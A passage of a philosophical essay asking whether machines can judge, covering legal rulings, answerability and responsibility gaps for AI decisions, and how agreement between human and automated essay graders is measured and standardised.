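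Volokh's reply works well for one judge at a time. But Robby's opinions are right or wrong by the panel's standard, and the panel can recognise a ruling that fits the law because its members learned the law by taking part in it. If Robbys also replaced the panel, the lawyers and the legislators, it would be hard to say what made their way of continuing a line of precedent correct. So somebody has to follow rules in the full sense, even if the judge doesn't have to in every case.

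Kerr and Mathen's own story is also a problem for their argument. If following a rule correctly depends on a shared practice and not on something inside the person, we shouldn't be able to infer much from the surgeons' discovery about whether the Chief Justice had followed the law. The robot had no childhood, but it had spent decades among lawyers and judges. Kerr and Mathen could answer that words such as "cruel" or "reasonable" get their meaning from ordinary life, which people learn about long before law school. This is plausible, but then a judge without that background should eventually apply these words strangely, and nobody had noticed anything strange about this one.

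### Reckoning and the first-person standpoint

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which he defines as deliberation that involves ethical commitment and responsible action suited to the situation. Someone who judges holds her picture of the world accountable to the world itself. A program that classifies a chest X-ray is reckoning. A radiologist who sees an odd shadow and asks for another X-ray in case it was a necklace is thinking about the patient as well as the image.

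Engineers could also build a program that asks for another image. Smith can reply that the program still wouldn't care whether the patient was ill, which seems right if it just follows a rule for odd shadows. But the same radiologist, reading her eightieth image of the day, may also be sorting pictures without much thought for the patients. So Smith's distinction is between two ways of working, and people don't always work in the better way. Whether a machine could ever do so depends on what caring consists of, which the distinction alone doesn't settle.

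In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) assumes that machines will eventually be better than we are at everything factual, including predicting what courts will do and writing persuasive legal arguments. He thinks they may still be unable to judge, for three reasons that build on one another.

1. Legal practice requires moral judgments.
2. Moral judgments require a first-person standpoint, which is the standpoint of someone who has to decide.
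3. Computers cannot have a first-person standpoint.

Davis describes his essay as the beginnings of an argument. Its first step, that judges need moral judgment to apply the law, is the easiest to accept. According to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a judge must ask both how well an interpretation fits the existing legal sources and how well morality justifies it. Davis thinks a machine might soon be better than people at assessing fit. Legal positivists deny that the content of law ultimately depends on morality, but they generally agree that judges often need moral judgment to apply it.

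As an example of the second step, even if a friend can predict with certainty that you'll keep a promise, you can't learn from her prediction whether you ought to keep it, and you still have to decide. Davis suggests that progress with facts may bring no progress with values, just as multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

Volokh could accept all this and still want a machine judge. He points out in a footnote that a panel of Kantians could select the program whose rulings they thought morally right, so the values would come from people. Davis's account of Dworkin complicates this, because questions of fit and justification are mixed together at every stage, from whether to consult a statute's history to what one of its words means. People would have to check the machine's moral sense across a wide range of cases, not just give it a list of values, although Volokh's test is meant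 to do something like that.

The third step is the weakest. Davis argues that science has no account of consciousness, free will or the unified self that matches what deciding is like from the inside, and that AI seems to be a product of science. But brains are physical objects too, and science also describes them from the outside. If the gap in the scientific account doesn't prevent a brain from having a first-person standpoint, it can't show that a computer lacks one. Davis would need to identify a relevant difference between brains and computers.

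### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, argued for such a difference in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a hostile review, and the two exchanged replies that April. McCarthy thought one of the book's main points was that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people.

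In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) protested that he had written nearly the opposite. He had written in his book that he could see no way to bound the intelligence a computer might attain. He argued that because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, its intelligence must always be alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs".

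*The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes Weizenbaum as saying that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. He adds that some of their decisions may be correct, but that they are always made "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore granted much of what the argument from equal output assumes and still concluded that computers should not be given these tasks.

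Weizenbaum's main example in the exchange with McCarthy was psychotherapy. He compared a program that "cured" patients to a prefrontal lobotomy, which also cures certain disorders while doing other harm. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and he couldn't see how that would count as a cure. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If a good result includes the patient's view of herself, a therapy that damages that view produces a worse result, and someone who cares only about results can object to it too.

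McCarthy also rejected the argument from experience. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experience from other people and yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This is a good objection to the idea that understanding people requires the usual senses. But deaf-blind people have human bodies and needs, and other people raise them. Weizenbaum's argument was about that kind of upbringing, so the example doesn't show that a computer could do without it.

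McCarthy proposed a public debate at MIT, and one of his topics was whether it is impossible for a computer to understand humans. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still placed no limit on what a program might learn about us. He wrote that it might know more about humans than we know about ourselves, just as we know more about dogs and apes than they do. He admitted that this was just an opinion and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies.

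The comparison with dogs helps Weizenbaum more than McCarthy seems to have noticed. A vet knows far more than a dog does about how dogs work, but her intelligence is still alien to the dog's. A program could know everything about human beings in this way and remain as alien as Weizenbaum said. So they disagreed partly about whether judging people well requires knowledge about them or a life like theirs.

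### Seven claimed differences

Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have revived the dispute. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) accept that these models now routinely pass the Turing test but deny that the models judge. They divide human judgment into seven stages and claim that the models do something fundamentally different at each one.

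| Claimed difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from perception and social contact | start from text |
| Parsing | take in a situation with people and intentions in it | cut text into short strings |
| Experience | draw on remembered events, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | have emotions and goals | have no aims of their own |
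| Causality | reason about causes and about what might have happened | rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | must always produce an output |
| Value | commit themselves, with something at stake | predict words, with nothing at stake |

The list is based on the idea that a language model writes by taking a random walk. Given the words so far, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, the model assigns each possible next word a probability, *P*(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ). It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this process distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones but not true ones from false ones, and that a conclusion is simply where the walk ends.

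The formula is accurate, but it doesn't specify how the model arrives at the probabilities. They could come from a huge lookup table, or from a process that works out what the evidence supports and then gives a high probability to the words that state it. Someone who knew you well enough could describe your typing with such a formula, and you would still have beliefs.

The comparison of stages also isn't quite fair. At the parsing stage, it compares a person's grasp of a whole social situation with a model's splitting of text into pieces, which can turn "therapist" into "the rapist". Splitting is only the first step in processing the text, so a better human counterpart would be the retina's response to light, which also involves no grasp of the situation. Whether a model represents the situation at a later step is a separate question, which experiments on how models reach their verdicts can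 address more directly.

Many of the examples that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give are mistakes made by models, such as taking sarcasm for sincerity or accepting physically impossible events. In one case, models consistently answered that nobody should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing a woman for the same purpose. These mistakes are good evidence that a machine's verdicts are worse than a person's, but they aren't evidence about whether a machine with equally good verdicts would be judging. The examples also go out of date as models improve.

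The claim about metacognition should be fairly easy to test. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only producing likely words. But if it writes those words much more often when its answer would have been wrong, something inside it must carry information about the model's reliability. That information would let the model withhold a verdict when it should, though it may not be doubt as a person feels it.

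The absence of motives and stakes is harder to dismiss. A language model doesn't lose its job or lie awake after a bad decision. We prefer judges to have no personal stake in a case, and we forbid them to hear one if they'd profit from a particular result, but we still expect them to care about getting it right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that a model cares about truth or consequences at all.

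They add that the danger remains even when the model's answers are correct. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. Someone who accepts a doctor's diagnosis hasn't weighed the evidence either, but the doctor has. If a model supplies the diagnosis and only matches patterns of words, perhaps nobody has weighed it. This worry depends on the seven differences being real, and it is serious if they are.

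Even if all seven are real, most of them describe how people happen to judge, and it takes a further argument to show that judging requires them. A judge who lost her memory of past events but kept her knowledge of the law might still decide a contract case well, so remembering events doesn't seem essential. McCarthy's example of deaf-blind people raises a similar problem for arguments that rely too heavily on sight and hearing.

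Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. This conflicts with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' low opinion of the models' abilities, but not with Weizenbaum's 1976 view that a computer could have any degree of intelligence and still be alien. Anyone defending the sameness claim has to show both that the models are highly intelligent and that their intelligence is of the same kind as ours.

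### If the outputs never differed

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a machine's rulings would lack something we expect of legal decisions even if they exactly matched a good judge's. He imagines a universe where patterns in existing texts determine every future text. A "syntax monster" there studies the documents in a case and predicts, word for word, the ruling that a human judge would have written. The people then let the monster replace their judges.

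Suppose the monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster's only explanation is that certain patterns of letters occur with certain frequencies in other documents, which gives Tom no reason to pay. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave if a human judge's only explanation were that she had missed lunch.

But Tom also has the written ruling, which may say that he promised Chris the money. If he did, that is a reason to pay, whoever or whatever printed the ruling. The monster could presumably also predict how the judge would answer Tom's questions. So Tom gets a justification, but it isn't connected to the decision, because the monster didn't rule against him *because* he had made a promise.

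Human judges don't always have this connection either. Volokh observes that people often can't tell why they reached a judgment and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. A judge might sentence someone harshly because she is hungry, then write an excellent opinion about precedent. But we would think less of her sentence if we learned that hunger had caused it. Volokh himself says that we want judges to act on their real views and would condemn one who ruled to please the voters. So we seem to care about the connection, at least in people.

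We care why a judge rules as she does partly because her reasons help us predict how she will rule in other cases. A judge who rules against Tom because he made a promise would rule differently if he hadn't, while one who rules against him because she is hungry is likely to get other cases wrong. In any real court, we know only that a machine has agreed with good judges so far. Evidence that it responds to the right reasons would give us grounds to expect it to keep agreeing. If we stipulate that its outputs never differ from theirs, we no longer need understanding to predict its rulings.

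It is also uncertain whether real machines resemble the monster. Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only match patterns, and he argues that any AI that reasons from correlations has the same defect. But his story also includes a Martian who predicts human rulings from the movements of particles without mentioning reasons, even though the human judge has them. A complete description of a machine in terms of correlations might likewise leave out reasons that the machine has.

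If a real machine were like the monster and was never wrong, Tom would have no complaint about the result or the reasons in the ruling. He could complain only that nobody had considered his case and concluded that he ought to pay.

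## The case that a judge must be able to answer for the verdict

Tom could also complain that nobody is *answerable* for the monster's ruling. If he thinks it is wrong, he can't ask anyone for their reasons, criticise anyone or expect anyone to correct it. Critics who stress answerability can accept that a machine understands the cases it decides. For them, judging is an act that someone must answer for, so two identical verdicts can be different acts if someone is answerable for only one of them.

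Suppose an engineer inspects a footbridge and signs a statement that it will carry two hundred people. She has given her word to people who will rely on it, and they will hold her responsible if the bridge sags. A passer-by who says the same thing has only offered an opinion, like the spectator who agrees with the jury. If judging is more like signing the statement than offering an opinion, a machine could match every verdict a judge gives without doing what the judge does.

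### Grades that teach and grades that certify

Schulz thinks of grading as a teacher's attempt to change a student. A mechanic's estimate lists what is broken and what it will cost to fix, but a good teacher also considers what the student could become. Such a teacher gives a gifted student a further problem on a paper that would have passed anyway, and warns another student off a line of thought she knows leads nowhere. She may even give an intelligent but lazy student a lower mark than his work merits, and a struggling but passionate student a higher one.

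Volokh called John Henry's victory over the steam drill pointless, but Schulz thinks the mistake was to hold the race at all. Henry may have been working to support a family or to buy other people out of slavery, while the drill had no reasons for working. Yet Schulz accepts that machines may dig tunnels, so a lack of reasons can rule a machine out only if it matters to the people who receive the result. Train passengers don't mind why anyone dug the tunnel, but a student may care very much about her teacher's reasons for marking her down.

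The adjusted marks are harder to defend. Suppose the lazy student's essay deserves 70 and the struggling student's 62, and the teacher gives them 64 and 66. Each mark may help its recipient learn. But a scholarship committee that uses the marks will unfairly rank the weaker essay first, and the lazy student may lose money because of a judgment about his character that the committee doesn't know was made. The 64 is a false sign, a term Schulz uses in discussing plagiarism, because it appears to measure the quality of the essay but doesn't.

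The teacher can avoid this by recording the accurate mark and putting the encouragement in her comments. Schulz himself says that his principle is far truer of written comments than of marks. But he has little patience with certification, which he associates with a "consumerist" view that grades tell employers what they are buying. He recalls a student who appealed a grade because a higher one couldn't hurt and might help her get a job. But a patient also relies on certificates to know that her surgeon passed his examinations, and she would object if an examiner had raised his mark to encourage him.

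Schulz adds that a machine can't change its mind partway through marking, as an honest professor might when an essay contains an argument she has never met. Such a change of mind is valuable in a seminar but a nuisance for an examiner. If the fortieth essay convinces her that Hamlet was right to delay, she has marked thirty-nine by a standard she no longer accepts and has to go back to them.

So Schulz has a good case against replacing teachers with software and a weaker one against using software to certify. But certifying is also an act, even though it leaves no room for charity. An examiner who certifies a mark vouches for it, as the engineer vouches for the bridge, and when a program produces the mark, the student can reasonably ask who vouches for it.

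### Answerability, blame and liability

A student with a wrong grade may want an explanation, someone to blame or compensation, and she can be entitled to one of these without being entitled to the others. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, separates them with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, so nobody should blame him. But if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them. They may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. An eyewitness could describe the same events without owing anybody an account of her own conduct.

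On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. Some philosophers think this is too broad. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so on his view the driver isn't answerable. But both sides can agree that the parents may ask their questions before they know whether the driver was at fault. A student is usually in the same position when she first sees a surprising mark.

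Blame requires more than answerability, typically that the person was careless or meant harm. Legal liability can require neither. Under strict liability a person may have to pay however careful she was, and an insurer pays for accidents it had no part in. Someone can also be answerable for a mistake, and even to blame for it, without being liable. An American judge often has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn her ruling, but the losing party generally can't sue her for damages, however bad her mistake was.

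### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which we can't fairly hold any person responsible because a machine made the decision. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the argument to weapons three years later. Their combined argument is as follows.

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a decision only if she could foresee it and had control over it.
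2. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee its particular decisions.
3. The people who use the machine don't control those decisions.
4. The machine itself is not something we can blame.
5. So when it makes a harmful decision, we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

With an ordinary machine, Matthias says, the maker transfers control to the user through the instructions. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving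 the factory, and nobody in the building had set it to avoid that floor. Matthias doesn't think we could realistically give up such machines, so he concludes that law and morality will have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army about its limitations. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices also stop being theirs, just as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The commanding officer would answer for an artillery shell that landed off target, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing her means punishing her for a decision she didn't make. Punishing the weapon would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. Sparrow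 concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, because even an enemy deserves to have someone answer for his death.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but too young to bear the responsibility. The comparison also exposes a flaw in the argument, because we don't excuse an officer who sends children into battle and can't control them. His lack of control is part of what we blame him for. Sparrow can reply that the officer is responsible only for sending the children, not for each killing. That may be true, but the victims' relatives would still have somebody to accuse.

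Matthias's argument about foresight has a similar problem. He accepts that a maker might know that 97 per cent of its lifts perform very close to their best, but he thinks such statistics don't help us to assign responsibility, because they don't guarantee how any particular lift will perform. Yet a brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand will burst can't plead ignorance just because it doesn't know which one. The same applies to an examination board that knows its software gets three in every hundred marks badly wrong.

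Matthias's medical example supports the same conclusion. A program learns to recognise lung cancer cells under the microscope, and its designers accept more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, provided that everyone knew the program's limitations. But a healthy woman who has been told that she has cancer could still ask the programmer why the program errs on that side, and he would have a good answer, so he is answerable even though he is not to blame.

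The fourth step depends on what we want from the machine. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment, and Kiener with the obligation to explain and justify. Suffering may be necessary for punishment, but it isn't obviously necessary for answering for a decision. A company can't suffer, and we still demand explanations from it and make it pay. The philosopher Christian List has suggested that some AI systems might be responsible in a similar way. But a company has money and employees who can speak for it and change how it works, while a grading program so far has nothing comparable.

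### Whether anything is missing

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that machines create a responsibility gap. In the legal scholar John Danaher's summary of the argument, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to some human being. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting object of blame, then nobody ever was, and it makes no sense to complain that someone to blame is missing, just as we don't speak of a gap when lightning kills a cow.

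This seems right about blame but less so about answerability. Unlike a lightning strike, replacing a university's markers with software is someone's decision, and it takes away people whom students could have questioned. This year's students may therefore be worse off than last year's, even if nobody deserves blame for a single mark. Tigard's own account of why we hold people to account helps to explain the loss. Often, he writes, "we want to see that the future is better than the past". *Find the Gap*, which quotes this passage, argues that the people behind an automated system should become more answerable to those it affects, which treats answerability as something we can arrange.

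Kiener goes further and argues that AI makes too many people responsible. Suppose a self-driving car speeds up because its sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. It then skids and crashes because its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither the engineer nor the owner was at fault. Kiener holds that both must answer for the crash, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed to it.

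This abundance may not help much with verdicts. The lorry driver can give the parents an adequate answer by showing that he took care, because nobody supposes there was a good reason for their child to die. But a mark is supposed to rest on reasons. A dozen engineers and officials could each show a student that they worked carefully, and she still wouldn't know why her essay got 52.

How much a responsibility gap matters also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that lists five possible gaps. There may be nobody to give a public account of a harm, nobody to blame for it, nobody to pay for it, nobody with a duty to prevent it, and nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility. Few students with a wrong grade need to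 see anyone punished, and a board can correct the grade and refund the fee. It would be more serious for them if nobody could account for the grade or had the job of preventing the next mistake.

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces a tragic choice, because she fails somebody whatever she does. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was easy, by handing it to somebody else or by living with the burden. A machine would let the doctor hand over the choice without passing the burden to another person. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth having. A committee choosing between two equally deserving candidates for a scholarship might welcome it, although drawing lots would relieve the committee just as well without implying that one candidate was better. A wrong grade is not a tragic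 choice in this sense, because the examiners could have given the right mark, so they have no excuse for wanting to be rid of the responsibility.

### Taking responsibility in advance

If responsibility is something we can arrange, someone could accept it before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Sparrow worried that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, but it is much less unfair if she volunteered for it.

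It's less clear what she can volunteer for. If you promise to take the blame for whatever your brother does and he robs a bank, you may have to pay the money back, but you haven't become a bank robber. Likewise, an institution can take on duties to explain, correct and compensate for a mistake, and we can blame it if it neglects them, but blame for the mistake itself doesn't seem to transfer.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the debate repeats an older one about the significance of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible is largely a matter of being someone others may properly resent, then an agreement about whom to resent could do much to create responsibility. If responsibility depends on earlier facts, such as who had control, no agreement can create it. This dispute affects answerability less, because people take on duties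 to explain and correct things whenever they accept a job.

Whoever answers for a mark has to be able to judge the essay herself, so a signature alone is not enough. Schulz imagines a classroom that projects corrections onto students' papers for the professor to trace. The professor would have written every word of the comments by hand, but if a student asked why a paragraph was weak, she could only say that the words had appeared there.

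### Oaths and results

Volokh thinks a judge's responsibility is valuable only for what it produces. American judges swear an oath to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". An AI judge wouldn't be moved by fear of divine judgment or a sense of honour, but its programmers could make it ignore the parties' wealth, and testers could check that it did. He calls the oath, the judge's sense of individual responsibility and the public's assessment of her integrity "means to an end", the end being results that we think are fair and sound, reached without undue cost or delay.

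He is probably right about oaths. A judge takes one before anybody knows how she will decide, and if we could reliably test that, we would have little use for her promise. But answerability matters mostly after something has gone wrong. Suppose judges get 5 per cent of cases wrong and a machine gets 2 per cent wrong. The machine is more accurate, but that doesn't help a man whose case it got wrong. He needs someone who will listen to his objection and has the power to act on it.

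Volokh can accept this, because a correction is also a result. A court with a machine judge and a good system of appeals will produce sounder rulings than one with the machine alone, so he has a reason to want people who answer for its mistakes. He can't easily explain why we should want an answer that changes nothing. The lorry driver owes the parents a reply even though it won't bring their child back and, since he wasn't careless, he has nothing to improve. People who think a losing party deserves an answer in the same way may also think she has a further claim to be heard by a person.

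The two sides therefore disagree about whether someone other than the one who reaches a verdict can answer for it. The law already allows this to some extent. An American jury usually convicts without giving reasons, and nobody may punish the jurors for their verdict. Defenders of juries will say that other people answer for the trial, such as the trial judge who decided what evidence the jury could hear and the court that hears the appeal. In saying so, they concede that whoever reaches a verdict needn't answer for it personally, as long as somebody does.

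The critic can reply that jurors have at least considered the case. An examiner who upholds a program's mark on appeal gives her own reasons for it, not the program's. If the program doesn't judge, nobody had judged the essay until she read it, and nobody ever judges the essays of students who don't appeal. Whether this wrongs those students depends on what an exam board owes its candidates. If it owes each of them an act of judgment, it has failed nearly all of them, but it may have failed none if it owes them an accurate mark and a person who will judge the essay when they doubt the mark.

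### One wrong grade

Suppose a student argues in an examination essay that Hamlet imagines the ghost in his mother's room, where his mother sees nothing. The essay deserves 68 but gets 52, and the student loses a place at university as a result. A 52 might have been fair if she had called the ghost imaginary throughout the play, since Horatio and the guards see it in the first act. The table compares what happens if the mark came from her teacher, an examination board's human markers or the board's software.

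| | Teacher | Board with human markers | Board with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the mark? | the teacher | the marker, if he remembers; otherwise a senior examiner who rereads the essay | a senior examiner who rereads the essay; engineers, if the program has a general fault |
| Who can correct it? | the teacher | the board | the board |
| Who might be to blame? | the teacher, if she was careless | the marker, if he was careless; the board, if it overworked him | the board, if it tested the program badly; the supplier, if it hid a fault |

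The teacher is in the best position to explain the mark. She can say she thought the student had forgotten Horatio, the student can point to the sentence on her second page that limits the claim to one scene, and the mark can change that afternoon. But having the judge answer in person isn't always best for the person judged. If the teacher doesn't like admitting mistakes, the student may have nowhere else to go.

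The board's marker read four hundred essays in three weeks and doesn't remember this one. The senior examiner can explain why the essay deserves 68, but she can only guess why the marker gave it 52. The board sends the student a new mark and an apology. Many people would find that adequate, even though the examiner who answered for the original mark had no part in giving it. Anyone who accepts this arrangement but rejects marking by software has to explain why using software makes a difference.

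Replacing a human marker with a program can change whether anyone is to blame for a mistake. If a careful marker misreads an essay, nobody is much to blame, just as when a program misreads it. But if the marker skimmed the essay at midnight, the student can blame him, whereas she has nobody to blame if a program makes the same mistake and the exam board and the supplier have both done their work properly. That gap is real, though small if she still gets her place.

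The board may also find it easier to explain the program's mistake than the marker's. Matthias observes that we can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it, and he compares this to examining people, which we do because we can't look into their heads. The board's engineers can move the student's crucial sentence to the first page, run the essay again and see whether the mark rises. They couldn't repeat the experiment with the marker, because he would already have seen the essay. If the engineers find that the program undervalues essays that qualify their main claim late, the board can re-mark every essay in the country. It would need to, because a fault in the program affects every candidate who writes that way, while a careless marker harms only the four hundred candidates he marks.

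Even if the senior examiner catches the program's mistakes, all of this depends on her. She knows how to mark an essay on *Hamlet* because she learned by marking them, so she can tell the student that 52 was wrong. If software does all the marking for twenty years, the board may have nobody left who can confidently disagree with it. The board could still pay compensation and sign its letters, but when a student asked why her essay got 52, it could only tell her that the software gave it that mark.

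## What agreement between human and machine essay graders shows

Researchers who test grading software rarely have a senior examiner to tell them which marks are wrong, so they compare the software's marks with those people have already given the same essays. This measures how closely the software agrees with people, which isn't quite the same as how good its marks are. The result also depends on how the researchers measure agreement.

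### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, the percentage of essays to which two graders give the same score. *Adjacent agreement* is the percentage on which their scores differ by no more than a set amount, usually one point. Both are easy to understand, but they can be high even when one grader is poor. On a scale from 1 to 4, a program that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be within a point of the professor's score on every essay except those she gave a 1.

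Researchers therefore often prefer *quadratic weighted kappa*, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a study of AI graders for schools, gives the formula as

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got score *i* from one grader and *j* from the other. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share we'd expect if each grader gave the same scores, but to essays at random. *N* is the number of possible scores. On a six-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/25 and a three-point disagreement has a weight of 9/25. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as much as we'd expect by chance, as happens with the program that gives every essay a 3.

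### A thousand scripts

Suppose two graders mark the same 1,000 pass/fail scripts and each is right on 900. They are equally accurate, but replacing one with the other could still change some students' results. The number of changes depends on how many scripts both graders get wrong.

| The graders' mistakes | Results that change if we swap them | Mistakes by the first grader that the second would catch |
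|---|---|---|
| fall on the same scripts | 0 | 0 |
| are independent | 180 | 90 |
| never coincide | 200 | 100 |

If the mistakes are independent, the second grader is also wrong on a tenth of the first grader's 100 mistakes. That leaves 90 scripts that only the first gets wrong and 90 that only the second gets wrong. Swapping the graders takes a correct result from 90 students and gives one to 90 others. This may matter to the students, even if an exam board that cares only about its error rate can ignore it.

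The last column shows that a machine that makes the same mistakes as a human grader can replace the grader without harm but is useless for checking the grader's work. A board that wants a second opinion should prefer a machine that makes different mistakes.

In practice we can't check the figure of 900, because nobody has a list of the right answers. We see only the disagreements, and 180 disagreements could also come from one perfect grader and another who is right on just 820 scripts. A student who would have passed under the old examiner and fails under the machine might also have failed under a new human examiner. A fair test of the machine, as with edX's software, is therefore whether it changes more results than a second human would.

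Kappa for these graders depends on how many scripts deserve to pass. If half do and the graders' mistakes are independent, kappa is 0.64. If 900 do, it is only 0.39, although each grader is still right nine times out of ten and they still disagree on 180 scripts. Kappa is lower because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is higher when nearly everyone passes. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports adjacent agreement alongside kappa partly for this reason, since its graders' scores clustered around the average.

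### Standards for replacing a grader

Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed a set of acceptance thresholds in 2012 that researchers still use. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) draws on them to assess grading software for French and lists three:

- Kappa between the machine and a human grader should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human graders.
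- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The 0.70 threshold comes from the idea that the machine should account for about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. It is lenient because the other half can remain unexplained, but it can also be strict. The two graders with a kappa of 0.64 would fall below it, though each is right on 900 of 1,000 scripts. The second threshold compares the machine with another human, which is the fair comparison, but it allows the machine to do slightly worse.

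*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more direct test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. The model and at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items.

1. The testers set one person's ratings aside.
2. On each item, they check whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
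3. They work out how often the model was at least as close as the person, and how often the person was at least as close as the model.
4. The model beats that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance, because people cost more. For experts, Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 percentage points.
5. The testers repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

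The test rightly compares the model with a second human, but the allowance lets a model pass without being as good as the people it replaces. If an expert were at least as close on 75 per cent of the items and the model on 65 per cent, the model would still beat the expert on this test, given enough items. A pass therefore supports a version of the substitution claim that takes cost into account. Someone who thinks the cost of an examiner shouldn't affect a student's mark could set the allowance at zero.

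Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten collections of ratings, including restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions, and in nine of them at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Success varied even within a task, as the models judged a lesion's colours well but had trouble with its shape. None of the collections contained student essays, but an exam board could run the test cheaply by having three examiners mark the same hundred scripts.

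### From word counts to the Hewlett study

Automated grading began in the 1960s with Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program measured surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. A linear regression then combined these to predict the score human graders would give. The method works because good writers tend to write more, and to write differently, so the features a computer can count are correlated with the less countable qualities that make an essay good.

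Later programs used more features on the same principle. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, developed one called e-rater. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that in 1999 e-rater became the first such program to score a large test with serious consequences, the GMAT for business school applicants. Automated scoring is appealing because large tests produce so many essays. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took another test, the GRE, and each wrote two essays.

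The best-known trial came in April of that year. Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner compared the scores that human readers and programs from nine testing companies gave to essays from school tests in six American states. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the study. Shermis's university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release, and newspapers reported that the study covered more than 22,000 essays.

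In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Les Perelman (2024), a writing scholar at MIT, points out that the study's test used only 4,343 of the 22,029 pieces of writing in the full collection. In five of the eight sets, the average piece was shorter than 175 words, which is a paragraph rather than an essay. In four of those five, the readers scored only whether the student had understood a text. One question was what had stopped airships from docking at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers, such as high winds and flammable gas. Perelman, who had taken only one programming class, in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key phrases.

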